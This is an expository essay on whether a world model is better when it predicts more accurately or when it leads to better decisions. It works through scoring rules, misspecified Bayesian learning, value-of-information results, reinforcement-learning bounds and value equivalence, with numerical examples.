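# Should a better world model predict better or lead to better action?

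## What a world model is, and two ways of scoring it

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the results of actions it might take. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The model may be a set of equations, a neural network or a rough, unwritten sense of how things go. There are two ways to score a model. Predictive accuracy is how closely its forecasts match what happens, and performance is how well the agent does when it acts on the model. A model that scores well on one usually scores well on the other, so people rarely distinguish them. But a model closer to the truth can lead to worse choices than one further away, and economists, statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers then disagree about which model is better.

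*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Taking such a shortcut requires something like a map, rather than only a memorised series of turns.

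AI researchers now use the term "world model" for different things. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what would follow from an agent's actions and how good the result would be. The broad sense includes any system that generates future states, such as a video generator. The dispute over scoring depends on the narrow sense, because a model can help choose between actions only if it predicts what each would lead to.

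Definitions of a world model lean towards one side or the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources, and says that prediction should serve understanding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says that a model has to capture the properties that matter for its intended use and can leave out the rest.

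### From forecasts to actions

Suppose an agent has a list of possible actions. For each action a, its model m gives a probability m(y | a) to every outcome y. The agent also has a payoff u(a, y) for each combination of action and outcome. It weights the payoffs by the probabilities and adds them up:

Expected payoff of a under m = Σ m(y | a) × u(a, y), summed over all outcomes y

Then it takes the action with the highest total.

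When one action leads to another, the agent applies the same procedure to sequences of actions. In the version Zhu describes for reaching a goal, the agent predicts where each candidate sequence would lead, picks the one that ends nearest the goal, carries out only its first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning limits the damage from bad forecasts. Alternatively, the agent can use the model as a simulator and practise inside it until it has a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

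The "given a" in m(y | a) matters because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a model can predict well what usually happens and still be wrong about what would happen if the agent did something else. A model built from recordings of careful drivers might forecast traffic very well but be useless for predicting what happens if the driver brakes hard on ice. So a claim about a model's accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies what the model was tested on. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that turns every observation into the same constant. Such a system can predict its own next internal state perfectly, but it is no help with any decision.

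### Scoring the forecasts

Take a yes-or-no event. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two commonest accuracy scores are:

Log score = ln(probability the model gave to what happened); higher is better

Brier score = (q − y)²; lower is better

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. A forecaster who gave that result a 55% chance gets a log score of ln 0.55, or about −0.60, while one who gave it no chance gets minus infinity. By contrast, the worst possible Brier score on a yes-or-no question is 1.

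Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. A little algebra shows why his works. If the chance of "yes" is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

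p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty. Scoring by the plain distance between q and y can reward exaggeration instead. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The same algebra gives a measure of how far a model is from the truth. If p is now the true probability, (q − p)² is the price of the model's error, over and above the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) has the general form, in which the Brier score's measure of error is the squared distance between the forecast and the true distribution. For the log score, the corresponding quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the average log score lost by using the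 model's probabilities in place of the true ones:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It can change when the two probabilities are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, it is 0.154 when the true probability is 0.7 and the model's is 0.9, but 0.116 when the true probability is 0.9 and the model's is 0.7.

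Outside textbook examples, nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate either error directly. Comparing two models is easier, because the part of the expected score that depends only on p is the same for both and cancels. Their average scores on the same events therefore give a noisy estimate of which model is closer to p. MacKay calculates that if the true probabilities are 50%, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 0.1 still has about a 16% chance of getting a better Brier score over 100 questions than one who knows the true probabilities.

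### Scoring the choices

Performance is the payoff the agent really gets when it takes the actions its model recommends. Write a(m) for the action that comes out on top under model m, and p(y | a) for the true probabilities:

Performance of m = Σ p(y | a(m)) × u(a(m), y), summed over all outcomes y

The agent uses the model to choose an action, then receives the payoff that action earns in the real world. For an agent that acts many times, Yu and colleagues measure the payoff as the expected total of its discounted rewards, where each later reward is multiplied by one more discount factor than the reward before it.

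Regret is the payoff lost by taking the chosen action in place of the best one:

Regret of m = (highest expected payoff of any action, using the true probabilities) − (performance of m)

A model's forecasts affect these formulas only through the choice of a(m). A large error has no effect if the same action still ranks first, while a small error may do a lot of harm if it puts a different action first. Accuracy scores, by contrast, change smoothly with every change in the forecast. This difference is enough to make the two scores disagree if one further condition holds.

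### When the truth is not among the candidates

The further ingredient is misspecification. An agent that learns from data usually starts with a set of candidate models and lets the data choose among them. The set is misspecified if it leaves out the true process producing the data. In symbols, with Q for the true process and Qθ for the candidates, one for each setting θ in a set Θ:

Misspecified: Q ∉ {Qθ : θ ∈ Θ}

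Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give two broad reasons why agents end up with misspecified models. Some agents have a bias they do not notice, such as overconfidence. Others simplify on purpose because the real environment is too complicated to represent.

The standard way to learn from data is Bayesian updating. The agent gives each candidate a starting weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate assigned to each new observation, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Under mild conditions, the weight concentrates on the truth if it is among the candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the weight still concentrates on a limited set of candidates when the truth is not among them. In Esponda and Pouzo's statement of the result, these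 are the candidates with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, and the weight on the rest shrinks exponentially, faster the further they are from the best.

The weight may never settle on one candidate if candidates tie. Suppose a Bayesian agent observes flips of a fair coin and considers only two candidates, one that puts the chance of heads at 0.25 and one that puts it at 0.75. Both are equally wrong, so the agent will swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

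Bayesian updating, then, picks the candidate that does best on the log score. Payoffs appear nowhere in the procedure.

### The coin

*Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Alice guesses each toss and earns a dollar when she is right. She is a Bayesian who considers only two possible values for the chance of heads, 0.45 and 0.9.

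Each head halves the odds in favour of 0.45, because that candidate gave heads half the probability that the other did. Each tail multiplies those odds by 5.5, which is 0.55 divided by 0.1. Ten typical tosses bring seven heads and three tails, and together they multiply the odds by about 1.3. That is slow at first, but it compounds. If she starts at even odds, a run of 100 tosses with the typical mix leaves them at about 14 to 1, and 500 leave them near 500,000 to 1. The KL divergences give the same verdict. With p = 0.7, the two terms of the formula, the first for heads and the second for tails, add up as follows:

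KL for the 0.45 model ≈ 0.309 − 0.182 = 0.127

KL for the 0.9 model ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

So Alice becomes certain that the chance of heads is 0.45. Tails then looks more likely than heads, she guesses tails every time, and she earns 30 cents a toss. Had she settled on 0.9, she would have guessed heads and earned 70 cents, exactly what she would earn if she knew the true chance. Her regret is 40 cents a toss, and more data will never reduce it. (Massari and Newton go on to construct a learning rule that does settle on 0.9.)

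Which model is more accurate in this example depends on the score, so the example is not clean evidence that accuracy and performance diverge. By the Brier score, the 0.9 model is more accurate, because its squared gap from the truth is 0.04, compared with 0.0625 for the 0.45 model. The log score reverses the order because it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily, and the 0.9 model gives tails a probability of only 0.1 when tails come up three times in ten. A defender of accuracy could fairly reply that Alice's trouble comes from using the wrong accuracy score.

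That reply fails for other candidates, such as 0.49 and 0.95. With everything else the same, 0.49 is nearer the truth on both measures but still loses.

| Chance of heads in the model | KL divergence | Squared gap | Guess | Dollars per toss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.127 | 0.0625 | tails | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.0400 | heads | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.090 | 0.0441 | tails | 0.30 | 0.40 |
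| 0.95 | 0.324 | 0.0625 | heads | 0.70 | 0 |

The guess depends only on whether the model's probability is above or below 0.5. The 0.95 model therefore leads to the better guess, even though its probability is much too high and the 0.49 model's is nearly right.

After a few hundred tosses, a sensible person would notice that heads were coming up 70% of the time and reject both candidates. Alice cannot, because she gave every other possibility zero weight at the start. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that agents in their framework never consider that their whole set of models might be wrong. This assumption is unrealistic for a coin, but less so for an economy or a robot's surroundings, where no single frequency exposes the error and every model simple enough to use leaves something out.

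The result also depends on the payoff. Massari and Newton consider a variant in which the agent splits a unit of investment between an asset that pays out on heads and one that pays out on tails, and values the payout by its logarithm. The best plan is to invest a share in the heads asset equal to the believed chance of heads, so the average payoff is the model's average log score. The 0.45 model now beats the 0.9 model by about 0.026 a toss, which reverses the earlier ranking by performance even though the coin and the models are the same. If accuracy is measured by the log score, accuracy and performance cannot disagree under this payoff, even though both models are wrong.

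### When the scores cannot conflict

The conflict also disappears in the general case where the true model is among the candidates, using it takes no resources, and nothing in the world reacts to the model.

The first condition matters most. An agent that acts on the true probabilities picks the action with the highest true expected payoff, so its regret is zero. Bayesian updating will lead the agent to those probabilities. A false model can match that payoff but not exceed it. In the coin game, a model of 0.9 does as well as the true one, and any model within 0.2 of the true chance leads to the right guess.

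The condition about computation is easy to forget because textbook agents calculate without using any time or computing power. When these are limited, a cruder model can lead to better action than the true one. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes two days to compute can't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, however accurate it is.

Every formula above assumes that the true probabilities don't depend on what the agent believes or announces, but they may. A rival who can tell what the agent believes may act differently because of it, and a widely trusted forecast of a bank run can cause one.

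Real agents seldom meet all three conditions, and the main views on what makes a model better part on four questions:

- How far do accuracy and performance separate in practice, with models learned from real data and not from a coin chosen to pull them apart?
- Does the agent have one fixed goal, so that its model only has to get a few choices right, or many goals, so that an error which is harmless for one may be costly for the next?
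- Do other agents change their behaviour because of what this agent believes?
- Do the agent's predictions change the probability of the things they predict?

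## The case for judging a model by its predictions

Many statisticians and philosophers hold that the better model is the one whose predictions come closer to what happens, even though the log score favors the model that loses money in the example of Alice's coin. Some go further and hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes one set of beliefs better than another, as beliefs. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) calls this view accuracy-first epistemology.

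The practical argument is that anyone can measure a model's accuracy without knowing its users' goals. A weather service can check its forecasts against the weather without knowing whether people used them to plan a picnic or a harvest. To measure how well the forecasts guided people's actions, it would need to assign a value to every combination of action and outcome, and the people who build a model often don't know what others will use it for.

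Accuracy scores also extract more information from each observation. If Alice judges models only by the guesses they lead to, she can't distinguish a model that gives heads a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99, because both lead her to guess heads on every toss. Under the log score, the two models have different scores after the first toss.

That extra information becomes useful when the goal changes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two forecasts of the same event. If the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.8, averaging them gives 0.55, while multiplying their odds gives 0.63. Averaging is right if only one of the forecasts applies and each is equally likely to be that one, and multiplying is right if they draw on independent evidence and both started from even odds. Both results favour the same side of an even-money bet,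 so no one could tell from a record of such bets which formula was right. But someone offered a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens should buy it if the probability is 0.63 and refuse it if the probability is 0.55.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a precise version of the idea that every observation is worth having. He showed that observing something for free before making a choice never lowers an agent's expected utility, as she herself calculates it. Good had forerunners. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

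The proof is short. An agent who doesn't look has to pick one action for all the results she might have seen. An agent who looks can pick a separate action for each result, and nothing stops her from picking the same one every time. So looking gives her every option she had before, plus some more. With e for the result of the observation, y for the outcome and P for the agent's own probabilities:

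Σₑ [maxₐ Σ_y P(y, e) × u(a, y)] ≥ maxₐ [Σₑ Σ_y P(y, e) × u(a, y)]

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet on a racehorse and a free tip. Suppose the bettor thinks the tip is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the horse has a 70% chance of winning after a good tip and 20% after a bad one. Without the tip, she gives the horse a 45% chance and expects to lose 10 cents by betting, so she doesn't bet. With the tip, she bets only if it is good, and then expects to make 40 cents. Since she expects a good tip half the time, the tip is worth 20 cents to her.

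Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and knows that she will update in the Bayesian way. It also assumes that the observation is free, takes no time, closes off no other opportunity and doesn't affect the events that her payoff depends on. Ahmed and Salow argue that she must also be able to tell exactly what she has learned. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to three adjacent ones. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54, and since two of those numbers are even, she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even. At every even position she makes the opposite mistake. Offered 60-cent tickets that pay $1 on "odd" or on "even", she would buy the losing one whenever she looked, and she knows this in advance.

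Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever works like this. The example also works only if the viewer spreads her belief almost evenly over the three positions. If she put more than 40% on the middle one, she would not buy the losing ticket.

The words "by her own lights" matter more to the dispute over scoring than the clock does. Suppose Alice starts at even odds between 0.45 and 0.9. Her overall probability of heads is 0.675, so she guesses heads and expects to earn 67.5 cents a toss. She expects to earn 72.5 cents if she first watches a long run of tosses. If the chance of heads were 0.45, she would learn to guess tails and earn 55 cents, and if it were 0.9, she would guess heads and earn 90 cents. In fact the free evidence cuts her earnings from 70 cents to 30. Good's proof is still valid, but it calculates expected utility using Alice's probabilities, which give no weight to the true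 chance of heads. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against a misspecified set of candidates.

### How model error limits lost payoff

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The lemma shows that if a model is close enough to the truth everywhere, planning with it can reduce the reward an agent actually gets by only a limited amount.

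At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with some probability. With a discount factor of γ, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model has the rewards right but puts up to a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The original lemma then limits the error in the value of any policy as follows:

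Value error ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The squared term makes this limit grow very fast as γ approaches 1, which is to say as the agent looks further ahead. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace much of that growth to double counting. The usual proof adds a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step, so an error of 1% a step comes to 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. That share shrinks by at most 1% of itself at each step, so at least 37% of it is left after 100 steps. Their limit is the smallest one that holds in every case:

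Value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice this amount, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. With δ at 1%, the formulas give these figures:

| Discount factor | Highest possible total reward | Original limit on value error | Lobel and Parr's limit | Limit on the loss from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
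| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,818 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, misplacing 1% of the probability at each step can reduce the agent's total reward by at most about a sixth of the highest possible total. At 0.99, even the improved bound guarantees almost nothing, and at 0.999 it exceeds the most the agent could lose. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10% of the maximum at 0.999 would require a model that misplaces at most about one part in 19,000 of the probability at each step.

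The actual loss can be small even when the guarantee is weak. Lobel and Parr use an example to show that their limit is the best possible. In it, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model predicts a small chance at each step of dropping into a state with no reward. The model therefore badly underestimates the value of the agent's state, but the agent has no choice of actions, so the error doesn't reduce its reward.

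Requiring the model to be close to the truth "everywhere" is also demanding, because nobody tests a model in every state with every action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the data instead. This version adds a term that grows as the agent's policy departs from the one that produced the data. A low average error on old data therefore gives the strongest guarantee when the two policies are similar.

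### Accuracy as an average over decisions

For yes-or-no events, there is an exact relation between accuracy and payoff. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from many simple decisions, each with its own threshold. (Emir Shuford and colleagues had found a formula of this kind in 1966, but according to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, it was Schervish who saw that the formula adds up decisions.)

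A threshold is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. In Levinstein's example, a person who carries an umbrella loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while a person who leaves it at home loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the chance of rain is x, the average loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so carrying it is better when x is above 0.4. Any choice between two actions that depends on a yes-or-no event has a threshold like this, unless one action is at least as good as the other whether or not the event happens.

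Tickets make the arithmetic easier. A ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, so the threshold for buying is c. Someone who buys it loses c if the event doesn't happen, and someone who refuses it misses a gain of 1 − c if the event does. Now offer tickets at every price between 0 and 1 to an agent whose model gives the event a probability of q, and let w(c) be the weight on the ticket with price c. The agent buys every ticket cheaper than q. The total weighted loss is:

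If the event does not happen: ∫ c × w(c) dc, from 0 to q

If the event happens: ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from q to 1

Giving every price the same weight produces the Brier score. With w(c) = 2, where the 2 only sets the scale, the first integral is q² and the second is (1 − q)², which are the Brier scores for the two outcomes. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the same derivation.

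For the log score the weight is w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which cancels one factor in each integral:

If the event does not happen: ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc, from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q)

If the event happens: ∫ 1/c dc, from q to 1 = −ln q

These are the log scores with the sign reversed. The weight is 4 at a price of 50 cents and about 101 at a price of 1 cent, so the log score counts a decision at 1 cent about 25 times as heavily as one at 50 cents. This is why a confident forecast that turns out wrong gets such a bad log score.

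The same method gives a model's distance from the truth. If the true probability is p, a model that predicts q leads to the wrong choice only at prices c between q and p. There, the wrong choice costs |p − c| on average, which is the regret for that ticket. Adding up the regrets with the Brier weights gives (q − p)², and using the log weights gives the KL divergence. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the general result for any set of weights.

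This explains the coin example, where the true chance of heads is 0.7. An agent using the 0.45 model refuses tickets priced between 45 and 70 cents, even though they are worth buying. An agent using the 0.9 model overpays for tickets priced between 70 and 90 cents.

| Price of a ticket on heads | Regret with the 0.45 model | Regret with the 0.9 model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.50 | $0.20 | 0 |
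| $0.60 | $0.10 | 0 |
| $0.80 | 0 | $0.10 |
| $0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's guessing game is an even-money bet, equivalent to a ticket price of 50 cents, which is in the range where the 0.45 model leads to the wrong choice. Her regret was 40 cents rather than 20 because a wrong guess costs her a dollar, twice what is at stake on a 50-cent ticket. If prices were spread evenly from nothing to a dollar, the 0.45 model would cost her an average of 3.1 cents a ticket and the 0.9 model 2.0 cents, so the 0.9 model would rank first, as it does under the Brier score. The log score puts enough extra weight on prices between 70 and 90 cents, compared with those between 45 and 70, to rank the 0.45 model first.

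Accuracy, then, is average performance over a chosen spread of decisions. A model that predicts 0.49 can beat one that predicts 0.95 on both scores and still lose Alice money, because she faces only one of those decisions, and it is one the 0.49 model gets wrong. A defender of accuracy can reply that a single decision is too small a sample for judging the models.

### Which decisions count

Schervish's result helps with an old problem for the accuracy view. Its defenders need proper scoring rules, but it is hard to say why a purely intellectual interest in truth should require them. The plain distance between belief and outcome seems just as natural a measure, though it rewards exaggeration. In Levinstein's example of a random draw from an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, it even gives a better score to a person who assigns each colour a probability of zero than to one who assigns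 each a third, whichever ball comes out. The idea of closeness to the truth doesn't rule out such a measure, but practical value does, because an agent who doesn't yet know which tickets she will be offered, and who averages her losses over all of them, ends up with a proper scoring rule.

On this defence, accuracy no longer looks independent of goals, because somebody has to choose the weights. The choice often matters in practice. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), it is not uncommon for different proper scores to rank the same forecasts differently, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one score. All proper scores are sure to agree on two models only when one model's range of wrong choices lies inside the other's. For the coin, a model of 0.6 is at least as good as one of 0.45 at every price, but when two models fall on opposite sides of the truth, their ranking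 depends on the weights.

In 2017, Melissa Assel and colleagues objected to the use of the Brier score in medicine on these grounds. They pointed out that equal weights count thresholds no clinician would consider. For a biopsy, the sensible range might be a 5% to 20% chance of cancer, so a model's performance at 80% is irrelevant. Flores and colleagues respond to this critique by keeping the averaging but limiting it to the plausible range. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) makes a similar case for unequal weights. If ticket prices on the coin are spread evenly between 40 and 60 cents, the 0.45 model costs Alice about 13 cents a ticket and the 0.9 model costs her nothing, so a score limited to that range would have picked the right model for her.

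Machine learning researchers more often make the opposite mistake. Flores and colleagues used a language model to check which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers reported accuracy, the share of yes-or-no guesses that were correct. Accuracy usually relies on a single threshold of 0.5, and it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or the log score.

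The same problem arises in choosing which questions to ask. Levinstein notes that people are far more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara holds an odd number of grains of sand, so a sensible overall score gives rain more weight. Even for a single question, the right weights may not match any standard score. Someone insuring a house cares a lot whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, as the log score would suggest, but hardly at all whether it is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Anyone making a claim about accuracy therefore has to state the weights as well as the questions, although a broad spread is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what is coming.

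Levinstein's version of the argument also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor her actions change the chance of the event.

### Ranking biases over all decisions

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, use no weights. They count one learning bias as less harmful than another only if it leads to a higher true expected payoff in every decision problem. Smaller errors are less harmful on this test when there is a single observation, but with many observations a large bias can be less harmful than a tiny one.

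In the 2021 working version, Frick and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a person who learns about her own ability from good and bad news. Suppose good news comes 80% of the time if her ability is high and 20% of the time if it is low. Each piece of good news should multiply the odds of high ability by 4, and each piece of bad news should divide them by 4. A biased learner raises these factors to some power, where 1 is correct and anything lower is an underreaction.

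Carol and Dora are two such learners, and both start at even odds. Carol uses a power of 0.05 for all news, so she barely reacts to any of it. Dora reads good news correctly but slightly discounts bad news, using a power of 0.9. After one piece of good news, the correct probability of high ability is 80%. Dora believes exactly that, while Carol has moved only to 52%. For anyone deciding at that point, Dora's bias is never more harmful than Carol's.

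With enough news, Carol does better than Dora. Carol's bias makes her much too cautious, but good and bad news still cancel out correctly for her, so she leans towards high ability only when the good news outnumbers the bad. Dora's errors all favour high ability, so she leans towards it even when only 48% of the news is good, and more news doesn't correct this.

Frick and colleagues' efficiency index measures how much this matters. They look for the confusing mix of news, the one that fits high and low ability equally well in the learner's eyes. For Carol, as for an unbiased learner, it is half good and half bad. For Dora it is 47.4% good. Then they ask how unusual that mix would be under the true probabilities, using the KL divergence of the mix from the true distribution:

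Efficiency index = the smaller, over the two states, of KL(confusing mix, true distribution of news in that state)

The chance of a run this misleading shrinks roughly as e^(−index × number of signals), and so does the chance of a wrong choice. The index is 0.223 for Carol and for an unbiased learner, and 0.188 for Dora. In the long run, Carol's chance of choosing wrongly halves about every 3.1 signals and Dora's about every 3.7. Frick and colleagues cite an experiment by Markus Mobius and others that put the powers at 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad. With those powers, the index here would be only 0.092, and the chance of a wrong choice would halve about every 7.6 signals.

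Frick and colleagues prove that the only biases to reach the unbiased learner's index are those that, like Carol's, apply one power to all news. Any such bias, however large, eventually beats any bias of another kind, however small. (This holds when both learners end up believing the truth. If the evidence drives both to the same wrong conclusion, as it drove Alice, slower learning is better.)

Carol eventually overtakes Dora at any fixed price, but the number of signals she needs depends on the price, which weakens this objection to the accuracy view. If her ability is high and 80 of 100 signals are good, she is 98.5% sure of it, so she would still refuse a 99-cent ticket that is almost certain to pay. However many signals arrive, there are still extreme prices at which she has not overtaken Dora. The Brier score, which averages over all prices, therefore always favours Dora. Carol's score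 on that typical run is about 0.0002, whereas Dora's expected score after 100 signals is below a billionth. Which of them has the better model depends on whether the decision or the amount of evidence is fixed first.

Another of Frick and colleagues' findings is harder to reconcile with the accuracy view, because it shows that a learner who considers the correct account can do worse than one who is certain of a wrong account. Suppose the first learner considers both the correct account, in which good news comes 80% of the time for high ability and 20% for low, and a rosier one, in which the figures are 95% and 40%. The second learner is certain of a single wrong account, with figures of 85% and 25%. Both eventually learn the true ability. But the rosier account gives the first learner another way to explain away mixed news, and her index is 0.092, compared with 0.138 for the second. After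 enough signals, she does worse in every decision problem where ability matters, even if she was nearly sure of the correct account from the start.

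## The case for judging a model by the actions it leads to

A hungry tourist in a strange city can take either a thin guide to restaurants and sights or a directory of every resident's home address. The directory contains far more information, and it would answer more questions drawn at random from all the facts about the city, but it wouldn't help the tourist find somewhere to eat.

Someone who judges models by accuracy can rightly reply that random facts make a bad test, and that the guide does better on questions about where to eat. But the tourist's purpose is the only reason to test it on those questions. More generally, any model small enough to use has to leave something out, and nobody can tell what can safely be left out without knowing what the model is for.

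A model can get a better accuracy score than another even if it leaves out what the agent needs to know to act well. Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors, one open and one locked, and walls painted one of eight colours. All sixteen combinations of open door and wall colour are equally likely, and the agent earns a dollar if it tries the open door. Its model can track either the open door or the colour, but not both. The door model gives the open door a probability of 1 and each colour a probability of 1/8. The colour model gives the right colour a probability of 1 and each door a 1/2 probability of being the open one. The table scores both models' predictions of the full combination, using the log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) and the Brier score summed over the sixteen combinations. Lower is better on both measures.

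| Model | Log loss | Brier score | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door model | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 | 0.875 | $1.00 |
| Colour model | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 | $0.50 |

The colour model predicts better on both the log score and the Brier score, yet an agent that relies on it fails half the time. Because the two scores agree, a defender of accuracy can't blame the log score here, as they could in the coin example. Weighting the two questions separately would put the door model first only if the door counted more than three times as much as the colour, because ln 8 is three times ln 2. The reason for such a weight is the dollar at stake, not anything in the data about the room.

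In other cases, two models get the same log score even though one leads to better action. A model with room for three yes-or-no facts can use them all to identify one colour in eight. It could instead store which door is open and use the other two facts to narrow the colour down to two. Either way its log loss is ln 2, but only the second choice always leads the agent to the open door. With room for a fourth fact, the model could store both the door and the exact colour.

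### What planning needs from a model

AI researchers have made this idea exact for agents that plan many steps ahead. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards that the agent collects by following the policy from there. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. An agent can therefore start with any guess v about how good each state is and improve the guess by applying this rule to every state s:

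(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [reward + γ × v(next state)], when the agent follows policy π from s

The rule T_π is called the Bellman operator of the policy. Each application multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so repeated applications converge to the true values. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 if γ is 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the updates give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching 10.

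The world model supplies the expected reward and the average of v over the possible next states, and planning of this kind uses nothing else from it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, where a function is any assignment of a number to each state:

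Two models are value equivalent for Π and V if T_π v is the same under both, for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose an action always leads to a middling state worth 5. A false model predicts a bad state worth 0 half the time and a good state worth 10 the other half. The average is 5 either way, so the agent makes the same plans. Yet the false model gets the worst possible log score, because it gives no probability to the middling state.

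### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Suppose the agent takes up a second goal, under which the same three states are worth 0, 8 and 10. The true average is now 8, but the false model still gives 5. Under the first goal, only models that give the bad and good states equal probabilities get the average right. Only the true model gets it right under both goals.

Adding policies has a similar effect. If an agent's only policy is to toss a coin between left and right, a model that swaps the results of the two actions will give it correct values. Adding the policy "always go left" exposes the swap.

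Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly the set shrinks. With the rewards known, a model of a world with n states and A actions has (n − 1) × n × A free numbers. If there are m policies and k functions, none of which is just a mixture of the others, the number left free is at most:

n × (n × A − m × k)

In a world with 100 states and four actions, a model starts with 39,600 free numbers.

| Number of functions | Most numbers left free with one policy | Most numbers left free with four policies |
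|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,000 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 0 |

Together, the policies need to cover every action in every state. Four policies are enough here if each always takes a different action. With only one policy, even 100 functions leave most of the model undetermined, because the agent never tests what the other actions would do.

The true model passes every test of this kind, and it is the only model that does if the tests cover enough policies and functions. An agent with narrower needs can use whichever acceptable model is easiest to learn or store. Even more models are acceptable if the agent itself is limited. For example, if it groups states into clusters and gives each cluster a single value, the model needs only the right probabilities of moving between clusters.

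The freedom to ignore everything else is also a weakness, because a new goal brings new functions, and the model can be arbitrarily wrong about those. The door model would be useless to an agent that later had to match the door's paint. One remedy is to make the goal an input. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if the agent's value function rates them equally for that goal. This still depends on the value function having learned to rate the goals the agent will later face.

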